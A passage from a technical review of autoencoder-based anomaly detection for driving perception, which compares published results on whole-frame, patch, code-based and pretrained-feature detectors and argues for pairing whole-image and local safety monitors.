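| Frozen features, indoor rooms | 0.994 | 0.997 |
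| Frozen features, roads in India | 0.893 | 0.960 |
| Frozen features, computer-generated roads | 0.994 | 0.975 |
| Ordinary autoencoder, average of all three | 0.522 | 0.35 |

The detector with frozen features did well, but less well on real roads in another country. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the KITTI images, the Monodepth2 version accepted a quarter of the images from India.

The last row is the clearest counterexample to the expected pattern. For this comparison, Hornauer and colleagues trained the encoder and the image decoder together from scratch, as in an ordinary autoencoder. It did no better than chance with one architecture and worse than chance with the other. The researchers looked at the reconstructions and found that the autoencoder copied images well whatever their source. Dilution cannot explain this failure, because the whole frame was unfamiliar and there was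 no normal background to dilute the error.

The frozen features were trained to estimate distances and apparently lack some of the information needed to reconstruct an unfamiliar scene accurately. The decoder could reproduce the outlines of unfamiliar scenes but got their colours wrong. Much of the detector's success may therefore depend on differences in colour, which are little help in detecting a grey object on a grey road.

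### Vehicles on an otherwise empty highway

In *Comparing autoencoder-based approaches for anomaly detection in highway driving scenario images*, Mosin, Staron and colleagues (2022) trained autoencoders on images of empty highways and treated cars, lorries, motorcycles and bicycles as anomalies. Their score was the sum of squared errors over the whole frame, which is equivalent to the average here.

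Most of their images came from two simulators. From Pro-SiVIC, which SMIRK also uses, they took 256 training images, 100 empty test images and 31 with vehicles, all reduced to 320 by 192 pixels. From CARLA, which renders more detailed scenery, they took 389 training images, 48 empty test images and 50 with vehicles, at 320 by 224 pixels. They compared a smaller and a larger network, each with and without skip connections. After 1,000 passes through the training data, the AUROCs were:

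| Network | Skip connections | Pro-SiVIC | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | yes | 0.976 | 0.525 |
| Smaller | no | 0.808 | 0.929 |
| Larger | yes | 0.898 | 0.993 |
| Larger | no | 0.902 | 0.332 |

The best results show that averaging over the frame does not always hide an object. Simulated backgrounds vary little, so even a small rise in the score can stand out. But the best network for one simulator performed at about chance level in the other, and Mosin and colleagues could tell which network was best only because they had test images with vehicles. Longer training could also worsen detection. On CARLA, the AUROC of the larger network without skip connections fell from 0.884 after 50 passes to 0.332 after 1,000.

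The highway test gave a good result in Pro-SiVIC, the simulator in which SMIRK's engineers gave up on whole frames, but the two tasks differ. Any visible object on the empty highway is an anomaly, so erasing vehicles from the copies does no harm, whereas SMIRK has to tell one object from another. Mosin and colleagues suggest including cars in the normal data next, which would bring the highway test closer to SMIRK's problem.

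### What recolouring the cars showed

Mosin and colleagues also changed the colour of the vehicles but not their size, shape or position. Most vehicles in the Pro-SiVIC images were yellow. When the researchers turned the yellow ones grey, the AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.976 to about 0.95, but the normalised score for one car fell from 0.246 to 0.101. When they removed colour from all the images and retrained the autoencoder, the AUROC dropped to between 0.70 and 0.73.

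This supports Meissen and colleagues' expectation that colour makes anomalies easier to detect than they are in greyscale brain scans. It also means a good average can depend on objects being conspicuously painted. The threshold was also sensitive to single images. The false-alarm rate was 5% when the threshold was set to catch 30 of the 31 vehicle images, but 61% when it was set to catch all 31.

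A pilot test on real photographs gave worse results. Mosin and colleagues selected 354 highway-like images from KITTI, trained on 266 images of empty roads, and tested on 57 of empty roads and 31 of roads with vehicles. The AUROC was 0.613. With so few test images, the standard error is about 0.06, so the result could be due to chance. A red car stood out in the error map, but a silver one hardly did, and the edges of treetops also produced large errors. The training set was small and the scenes were complex, so it is unclear which caused the poor result.

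### The same autoencoders on weather and on vehicles

Mosin and colleagues also retrained four of SelfOracle's autoencoders on their highway images. This allows a comparison of the same designs on scene-wide changes and on objects, using AUROCs from both studies:

| Autoencoder | Failures in altered weather and light | Vehicles, Pro-SiVIC | Vehicles, CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational | 0.924 | 0.845 | 0.202 |
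| Five fully connected layers | 0.911 | 0.897 | 0.165 |
| One hidden layer | 0.907 | 0.820 | 0.046 |
| Convolutional | 0.864 | 0.813 | 0.903 |

As expected, all four did somewhat worse on vehicles in Pro-SiVIC than on weather. On CARLA, three of them did far worse than chance, but the convolutional one did better than it had on weather.

Dilution pushes an AUROC towards 0.5, so it does not explain an AUROC of 0.046. That value means that an empty road had a higher error than a road with a vehicle in more than 95% of pairs. The vehicles, or something that came with them, strongly affected the score in the wrong direction. A plain car that hides textured scenery would have this effect. So would a set of empty test roads that happened to be harder to copy, which is hard to rule out with 48 such images. In neither case would giving the object more weight in the average be enough to fix the detector.

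### Sixteen kinds of trouble in a corridor

For *An Outlier Exposure Approach to Improve Visual Anomaly Detection Performance* (2022), Mantegazza, Giusti and colleagues drove a small wheeled robot through corridors in offices and university buildings. They trained an autoencoder with a 128-number code on 56,066 normal frames, reduced from 512 by 512 to 64 by 64 pixels. The test set contained 46,585 normal frames and 9,515 with anomalies. Scoring frames by reconstruction error over the whole image gave an AUROC of 0.67 with squared errors and 0.64 with absolute errors.

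This low figure is not clear evidence of dilution, because it averages over 16 types of anomaly. Some, such as a defocused camera, changed the whole frame. Others, such as screws on the floor, were small, and a person walking past could be anything in between. Ferreira and colleagues group camera faults with snow and fog and put unknown objects in a separate group, so the robot's test set mixes both groups. Mantegazza and colleagues do not report the autoencoder's result for each type, so the average could come from good detection of blur and poor detection of screws, or from mediocre detection of both.

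Shrinking a frame can also remove the detail that makes an object recognisable. Each pixel of the small image stands for a block of 8 by 8 original pixels. A screw measuring 24 by 8 pixels in the original would cover only three pixels in the small image, and would blend with the floor if it did not line up with the blocks.

### The error map on StreetHazards

In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) used the autoencoder's error map to score every pixel separately, rather than averaging the error over the frame. Their StreetHazards benchmark contains 1,280 by 720 pixel frames from the CARLA simulator, with 5,125 normal images for training and 1,500 test images that contain strange objects. The 250 objects include animals, furniture, aircraft and musical instruments. The researchers placed them in the simulated scene before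 rendering it, so the lighting matches and the objects have no visible cut-out edges.

A second benchmark, BDD-Anomaly, uses real road photographs of the same size. It has 6,280 training images and 810 test images. The anomalies are motorcycles, bicycles and trains, which cover 0.83% of the image on average, or about 7,600 pixels.

The autoencoder's AUROC was 0.661 on StreetHazards and 0.640 on BDD-Anomaly. Hendrycks and colleagues computed AUROC within each image and then averaged it over all images, so high error on foliage in one image could not mask an object in another, as it can when each image gets a single score. Even so, in about a third of the pairs of ordinary and anomalous pixels from the same image, the ordinary pixel had the higher error.

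The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) measures how many of the pixels with the highest errors belong to anomalies. A random map would score about the share of pixels that are anomalous, roughly 0.8% for BDD-Anomaly. The autoencoder scored 0.7%. Its errors were somewhat higher on anomalies overall, but the very highest errors were mostly on normal pixels.

These results show that much of the signal was missing before any averaging over the frame, but not how well averaging over each object would work. If the errors are roughly normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.661 corresponds to a separation of about 0.6 standard deviations for a single pixel. Averaging over an object's thousands of pixels would increase this separation by an amount that again depends on how strongly their errors are correlated.

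Other detectors did much better on StreetHazards, as results from 2019 and 2021 show. Fontanel, Cermelli and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Anomalies in Semantic Segmentation with Prototypes*, introduced the last one in the table, PAnS:

| Detector | AUROC | Normal pixels flagged when catching 95% of anomalous ones | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder error map | 0.661 | 91.7% | 2.2% |
| Low softmax confidence | 0.877 | 33.7% | 6.6% |
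| Low highest raw output (MaxLogit) | 0.893 | 26.5% | 10.6% |
| Distance from typical features of each class (PAnS) | 0.911 | 23.2% | 8.8% |

The last three detectors rely on a segmentation network trained with labelled classes, information the autoencoder lacks. The table therefore shows which approach worked better for a car that already had such a network, but it doesn't show how well each uses unlabelled images. Fontanel and colleagues attribute the autoencoder's poor result to street scenes being too complex for it to learn to reproduce properly. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise point to variation in layout and lighting, and contrast street scenes with medical scans and factory products, where error maps have been more successful.

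These figures do not represent the state of the art in 2026, and some newer results are not comparable with them. Ilyas and colleagues, for example, count how many unknown obstacles a detector finds in a street, so their 2026 results cannot simply be added to a table of pixel rankings.

### What a test of object size would need

It would be misleading to line up these studies by AUROC and read off the effect of size. The robot's 0.67 and the 0.66 on StreetHazards look alike, but one ranks whole frames and the other ranks pixels. SelfOracle's 0.924 refers to crashes. Comparisons within a study are more informative, although they answer different questions:

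| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Dawn and other conditions in Synthia | detector, test sequences | weather, season and light |
| Severe and milder weather for SelfOracle | simulator, type of autoencoder | strength and kind of weather |
| Frozen features and ordinary autoencoder | unfamiliar images | how the encoder was trained |
| Yellow and grey cars in Pro-SiVIC | autoencoder, size, shape and position | colour |
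| SelfOracle's designs on weather and vehicles | type of autoencoder | simulator, training images, labels and kind of anomaly |

Only the last comparison is between scene-wide changes and objects, and nearly everything else differs too. None of these studies varies an object's size while holding the rest fixed. StreetHazards contains objects of many sizes, but they also differ in shape, colour, texture and position.

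A simulator would make the missing experiment fairly easy. An engineer could render a street with a plain object in it, enlarge the object in steps, and repeat this for many streets. A familiar object of matching size and colour would have to go through the same steps, because otherwise the test would only show whether the autoencoder detects an added object of any kind. Moving the object closer would be a worse way to enlarge it, because its position on the road and the scenery behind it would also change.

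The outcome would help distinguish the failures. If dilution is the problem and background errors are correlated, doubling an object's width and height should quadruple the separation. In the earlier worked example, the separation would rise from 0.37 to about 1.5 standard deviations and the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.85. If the autoencoder reconstructs the object as accurately as the road behind it, the AUROC should stay near 0.5 at every size. If the object is easier to reconstruct than what it hides, enlarging it should push the AUROC further below 0.5.

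## Scoring smaller regions, features or latent codes instead

Dilution, textured backgrounds and accurate copies require different changes to the method. Scoring smaller regions reduces dilution. Scoring latent codes or features can catch a strange object that the autoencoder copies well, unless the network has already discarded the information about that object. Several of these changes require labels or examples of outliers, which a plain autoencoder doesn't need.

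### The price of taking the highest error

The simplest local score divides the error map into patches, averages the error within each patch and keeps the highest average. This removes most of the dilution, but as with the grid of 144 windows, every patch is another chance for a false alarm. If each of 1,000 independent patches exceeds the threshold in 0.1% of normal frames, the share of normal frames with at least one false alarm is

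1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

To reduce false alarms to 1% of frames, only about one normal patch in 100,000 may exceed the threshold. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the threshold has to rise from 3.1 to 4.3 standard deviations above the mean. An object that stands out in its own patch by 4.7 standard deviations, as the cropped object did in the worked example, would exceed the lower threshold about 95% of the time and the higher one about two thirds of the time. The whole-frame average with correlated errors would catch the object only 2.5% of the time at the same false-alarm rate.

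Neighbouring patches are not independent, and reconstruction errors are usually skewed towards high values, so the calculation is only a guide. An engineer can instead record the highest patch error in each normal frame and use the 99th percentile of those values as the threshold.

The maximum also tends to come from textured regions. In the earlier example of a plain panel in front of a hedge, the patch with the highest error would lie in the hedge with or without the panel. Averaging the k highest pixel errors makes the score less sensitive to a few bad pixels. With k set to 1% of a 752 by 480 frame, the score covers about 3,600 pixels, close to the size of the example object. But choosing k means guessing the object's size, and all k errors can still come from a hedge.

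Scoring small regions can work poorly even on the road surface alone. Vojir, Sipka and colleagues (2021), in *Road Anomaly Detection by Partial Image Reconstruction with Segmentation Coupling*, tested an older detector that reconstructs small patches of highway through a narrow code. To catch 95% of the anomalous pixels, the detector had to flag 87% of the normal ones, averaged over four road-image datasets. The evaluation covered only the road surface, so the false alarms did not come from trees or buildings.

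### Objects that never become a crop

Scoring crops means checking a few regions instead of a thousand, which makes false alarms easier to control. But an object never receives a score if the detector doesn't draw a box around it. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) found in *FindMeIfYouCan* that, in one widely used test, a detector trained on road scenes drew no box in 59% of the images of unfamiliar objects. The AUROC values that earlier papers reported for this test therefore describe only about 40% of its images.

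Montoya and colleagues then built a benchmark with labelled unknown objects, grouped by how much they resemble the classes a detector was trained on. For a detector trained on dogs, for example, a fox is a similar object. The methods they tested correctly identified about 14% of the similar unknown objects. In the least similar group, methods that score the detector's outputs identified about 3%, and methods that score its internal features identified 9%. The detectors were most likely to miss the strangest objects, which a safety monitor most needs to catch. The test images are everyday photographs rather than road scenes, so the shares on a road could be different.

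Lowering the detector's confidence threshold produces more boxes. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) also reports that the number of ignored objects depends largely on such settings. It describes training detectors with artificial outliers, which increased the number of boxes on unfamiliar objects by 25%. However, each additional box, like each additional patch, is another chance for a false alarm.

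### Rebuilding only the road

Vojir and colleagues check every pixel of the road, so they don't need boxes. Their detector, JSR-Net, starts with a frozen segmentation network trained on Cityscapes. A second network compresses the first network's features to four numbers at each position of a coarse grid and rebuilds the image from them.

JSR-Net compares the image and its copy in windows of 11 by 11 pixels, using their average brightness, contrast and pattern. This measure, called structural similarity, is less sensitive than squared error to a copy that is slightly too bright or too dark. Let e be the resulting error at a pixel, from 0 for a perfect match to 1. Apart from a small tolerance and a scaling factor, the reconstruction loss is

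L = (average of e on the road) + (average of 1 − e everywhere else)

The second term penalises accurate reconstructions of anything other than road, much as push-and-pull training penalises accurate reconstructions of disturbed images. To create non-road examples within the road area, the researchers added up to ten random polygons, filled with pieces of the surroundings or a random colour. A small final network then combines the error map with the segmentation network's outputs.

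The table shows averages over the four collections. Average precision summarises the same curve as AUPR.

| Version | Average precision | Normal road pixels flagged when catching 95% of anomalous ones |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation alone | 31.9% | 71.5% |
| Reconstruction alone | 62.2% | 19.4% |
| Both, multiplied together | 78.9% | 5.9% |
| Full method | 82.9% | 5.1% |
| Full method with squared error | 69.5% | 10.2% |
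| Full method without polygons | 60.9% | 11.5% |

Multiplying the two sources of information already gave most of the improvement. Replacing structural similarity with squared error lowered average precision by 13 points, and leaving out the polygons lowered it by 22. The method's success therefore depends on more than restricting the reconstruction to the road.

The method needs images with labelled road pixels, and it finds only objects on the road. It raises false alarms on long cracks and lane markings, and it works less well through a dirty window or on heavily compressed images. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026) describes a related approach for railway tracks. A network trained only on normal track images rebuilds a clean scene, and foreign objects show up in the error map.

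A later comparison suggests that JSR-Net performs poorly when conditions change. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) lists its AUPR as 74.2% on Lost and Found, a benchmark of road obstacles that resembles Cityscapes in lighting, camera and location. On the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, which includes night scenes and snow, its AUPR was 28.1%. The obstacles differ too, so the weather and light may not explain the whole drop. But a network trained to rebuild clear roads would probably rebuild a snowy one badly, even without obstacles.

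### Measuring the code as well as the copy

An object that the decoder copies accurately may still have an unusual code. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, therefore measure how far the code z of a new image lies from the codes of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance is

D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

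where μ is the average training code and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the numbers in the code vary and how they vary together. If the code has only one number, D is simply the distance from the average in standard deviations.

This detects the point (100, 100), which PCA rebuilt without error. If the normal points are spread evenly along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the distant point's code is about 345 standard deviations from their average code.

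Denouden and colleagues add the distance to the reconstruction error. They first divide each by its standard deviation on normal validation images, so that neither dominates the sum. They trained autoencoders on one handwritten digit at a time, with the other nine as outliers:

| Normal digit | Width of code | AUROC, reconstruction error | AUROC, combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.900 | 0.918 |
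| 2 | 64 | 0.696 | 0.937 |
| 2 | 512 | 0.691 | 0.662 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.861 | 0.912 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.920 | 0.802 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.778 | 0.836 |

With the code width that worked best for plain reconstruction error on each digit, the combined score outperformed the plain error for eight of the ten digits. It helped most when a fairly wide code let the autoencoder copy other digits well. It made detection much worse for the digit 5, whose best code had only two numbers. The combined score takes little extra computation, but the choice of code width still matters.

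A single average also works badly when normal images form several groups. Suppose images of pedestrians on the left have codes near −1 and images of pedestrians on the right have codes near +1. The average is 0, so an outlier halfway between the groups has a distance of 0 from it, while every normal image has a distance of about 1.

A more flexible model can represent separate groups of codes. Mantegazza and colleagues used a normalizing flow, an invertible network that maps the codes to a standard normal distribution and so assigns each code a probability density. On their corridor robot, flagging low-density codes gave an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.67 for the same autoencoder's reconstruction error. The flow took 5 milliseconds per frame on a desktop graphics card.

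Neither method can recover information that the encoder discards. If the encoder discards a screw on the floor, the frame has the same code as one without the screw. Code-based scores can therefore help when the autoencoder reproduces an anomaly accurately, but not when the encoder leaves it out of the code.

*Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications* (2021) cautions that earlier detectors based on variational autoencoders had reported good results only on single images, with training and test data from the same collection.

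### Rebuilding features instead of pixels

A hedge is hard to reconstruct pixel by pixel, but a classifier can recognise it without knowing the position of every leaf. Zhou (2022) therefore trains an autoencoder to reconstruct a classifier's features, the outputs of its second-to-last layer, in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

The obvious version of this idea failed. Classifiers tend to produce smaller feature values for unfamiliar images, and small values leave less room for error. Suppose a familiar image has a feature vector of length 10 and its copy is off by 2, while an unfamiliar image has a vector of length 4 and its copy is off by 1.2. The unfamiliar image has the lower error although its copy is relatively worse. Zhou corrects this by dividing by the length of the original vector f:

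error = ‖f − f̂‖ / ‖f‖

The errors in the example become 0.2 and 0.3, which puts them in the right order. Zhou tested each step with CIFAR-100 as the normal data and cropped pictures from two other collections as outliers:

| What the score measures | AUROC, Tiny ImageNet | AUROC, LSUN |
|---|---|---|
| Error of pixels | 0.892 | 0.700 |
| Error of features | 0.367 | 0.075 |
| Error of features, divided by length | 0.986 | 0.981 |
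| Full method | 0.994 | 0.990 |

The full method also checks whether the code resembles that of a confidently classified image. It rebuilds the features in two steps, so each decoder has to restore only what one layer removed.

The method needs a classifier trained with labels, and its success depends on that classifier. Zhou's preferred training settings reduced the CIFAR-100 accuracy of one of the two networks from 77% to 72%. The images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so these results are weak evidence of how well the method would detect a small object in a large road scene.

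*Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues, 2025) addresses a problem much closer to SMIRK's. It uses 64-by-64-pixel crops from a camera on a commuter train, with people and trains as the familiar classes. The outliers were 5,001 regions that an automatic system had wrongly proposed as objects.

Their variational autoencoder learns a prototype for each class, a typical code at the centre of that class's region. Training keeps normal codes near their prototype but not all at the same point, because the decoder could not then distinguish them. The detector flags a crop if either the reconstruction error or a score based on the distances to the prototypes is too high. It measures the reconstruction error with another pretrained network, whose features are calibrated to match human judgements of similarity.

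This detector reached an AUROC of 0.888 on the railway crops, among the best in the comparison. The researchers attribute this partly to the images varying little in viewpoint, weather and lighting. On the far more varied ImageNet photographs, it scored 0.801 against clearly different images, while a method based on nearest neighbours in a classifier's features scored 0.980. A prototype-based autoencoder may therefore suit a train on a fixed route better than a car that can drive anywhere.

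### Large pretrained vision models

Other detectors take their features from networks trained on very large and varied image collections. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) reduce each camera frame to a list of 512 to 1,536 features and model how these are distributed in Cityscapes. A frame counts as unfamiliar if its features have a low density under this model. This method still scores the whole image, but it does not average errors over pixels.

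The best combination used Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from text descriptions, with a normalizing flow. The table compares it with the best of seven established methods in each test, and with a similar encoder trained only on ImageNet:

| Unfamiliar images | Best established method, AUROC | ImageNet encoder, AUROC | Grounding DINO, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real obstacles (Lost and Found) | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
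| Artificially inserted objects | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Dense artificial fog | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Artificial raindrops on the lens | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The advantage was largest for objects, which the ordinary whole-image score handles poorly. However, the normal images in the first test come from Cityscapes and all the unfamiliar ones from Lost and Found, so the detector may partly have recognised the different streets instead of the obstacles. A test on Lost and Found frames without obstacles would help to settle this. The inserted objects are a better control because they appear in Cityscapes scenes, although the editing may leave its own traces.

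The results also depended strongly on how the researchers modelled the features. At a threshold that passed 95% of the normal frames, the same encoder accepted 2% of the frames with inserted objects when used with a flow, but 58% with a mixture of normal distributions. About 35% of the frames with light fog or real rain still passed as normal. Setting the alarm threshold required a few known outliers.

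In another test, Keser and colleagues ranked road images from India by the same density and kept the most familiar quarter. A segmentation network's accuracy, measured by the overlap between predicted and true regions, was 49.4% on that quarter, compared with 43.6% on the full set. The score therefore has some value as a warning of errors, although it is computed without the segmentation network.

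A whole-image score does not show where the object is. Methods that score each pixel do, and several recent ones also use pretrained models:

- *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) adds features from a model trained on images and text to an existing detector. On the Lost and Found part of the Fishyscapes benchmark, AUPR rose from 46.0% to 69.5%.
- *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines a similar model with a filter for the road area, and trains on no outliers. It reached an average precision of 75.0% on the same part of Fishyscapes when its text prompts also described unfamiliar objects.

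Pretrained features do not guarantee a good result. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) tests a large vision model without further training on 60 images of unusual road objects. The model's average precision was 50.0%, compared with 95.2% for *OoDDINO* (2025), which requires training and analyses the image at several levels.

### Training with known outliers

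Outlier exposure adds examples of outliers to the training data. The detector is then no longer unsupervised, but the examples don't have to be the same objects that will appear on the road. Developers of outlier detectors for driving often paste objects from general photo collections into street scenes.

Mantegazza and colleagues applied the technique to their normalizing flow. Let S(n) be the anomaly score of a normal frame and S(a) that of a known anomaly. The additional loss is

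max(0, 100 + S(n) − S(a))

If the normal frame scores 50 and the anomaly 120, the loss is 30. It falls to zero once the anomaly scores at least 100 more than the normal frame.

Using all 18,201 anomalous training frames raised the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.80. Using 64 frames raised it to 0.75, and using more than about 1,000 brought little further benefit. An ordinary classifier trained on the full set of normal and anomalous frames reached 0.73.

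Most of the gain came from types of anomaly that the training data already contained. Detection of other types improved only slightly, and only after training on more than six types of anomaly. A detector trained on boxes and puddles may therefore be much better at finding them but only slightly better at finding something new.

Shoeb and colleagues raise the same concern about road obstacles, because a detector can overfit to the outliers in its training data. They also point out that few researchers have studied how the choice of outliers affects the result. Their comparison includes these AUPR values:

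| Detector | Outliers in training | Obstacle track | Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low softmax confidence | no | 15.7% | 30.1% |
| Highest raw output, pretrained DINOv2 encoder | no | 42.7% | 60.2% |
| Maximized Entropy, same encoder | yes | 81.5% | 85.4% |
| PixOOD | no | 88.9% | 85.1% |
| RbA | yes | 95.1% | 79.3% |

The two detectors with the DINOv2 encoder suggest how much outlier exposure can add to a simple score. Maximized Entropy trains the network to be uncertain about the pasted objects. But detectors can also get good results without exposure. PixOOD used no outliers and did better than RbA on Lost and Found, and RbA without outliers still reached 87.9% on the obstacle track.

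### Which remedy fits which cause

| Remedy | Cause addressed | Cause left | Best recent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches, maximum or top k errors | dilution | texture, erasure and accurate copies | de la Rosa and colleagues: scoring blocks cut missed animals from 6.9% to 3.0% |
| Crops | dilution | objects without a box, accurate copies | Orglmeister and colleagues: AUROC of 0.888 on railway crops, with features and prototypes |
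| Rebuilding only the road | dilution, texture beside the road, accurate copies | cracks, markings, changed conditions, objects off the road | Shoeb and colleagues: AUPR of 74.2% in familiar conditions, 28.1% on the obstacle track |
| Distance or density of codes | accurate copies with unusual codes | erasure by the encoder | Mantegazza and colleagues: AUROC up from 0.67 to 0.73 |
| Rebuilding features | texture and irrelevant pixel detail | anything the features omit | Zhou: AUROC up from 0.892 to 0.994, on small photographs |
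| Density of pretrained features | texture, some dilution and erasure | light fog, real rain, location of the object | Keser and colleagues: AUROC of 0.95 on real obstacles |
| Known outliers | weak separation from normal data | types unlike the examples | Shoeb and colleagues: RbA's AUPR up from 87.9% to 95.1% |

Likelihood ratios are another remedy for texture, but they can make complex outliers harder to detect.

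### Why a whole-image monitor should run beside a local one

A local monitor relies on its surroundings looking roughly as they did in training. JSR-Net depends on the learned appearance of an empty road, and a crop score depends on a working object detector. Snow or darkness can make both unreliable across the entire frame. A whole-image monitor can detect such a change and warn the vehicle that its local alarms have become unreliable, but it may miss a box lying on a dry road in daylight, the kind of object a local monitor is meant to detect.

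Another reason, according to Keser and colleagues, is that when one part of an image has changed, other parts very likely contain changes that the system has not found. They therefore recommend that a safety mechanism process the complete image again. They don't measure how often this happens, but it is plausible for fog or a dirty lens, which rarely affect only one object.

The two monitors can also work at different speeds. The whole-image monitor can average its score over many frames, as in Sämann and Gross's test, while an obstacle requires a decision within a few frames. The vehicle might also respond differently to each monitor, slowing down or handing over control when conditions change and braking hard only for an obstacle in its path.

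If each monitor wrongly flags 1% of normal frames, running both will wrongly flag up to 2%. Engineers therefore need to set the two thresholds jointly. They also need to test for inputs that both monitors miss, such as a small object that the object detector misses on an otherwise familiar road.
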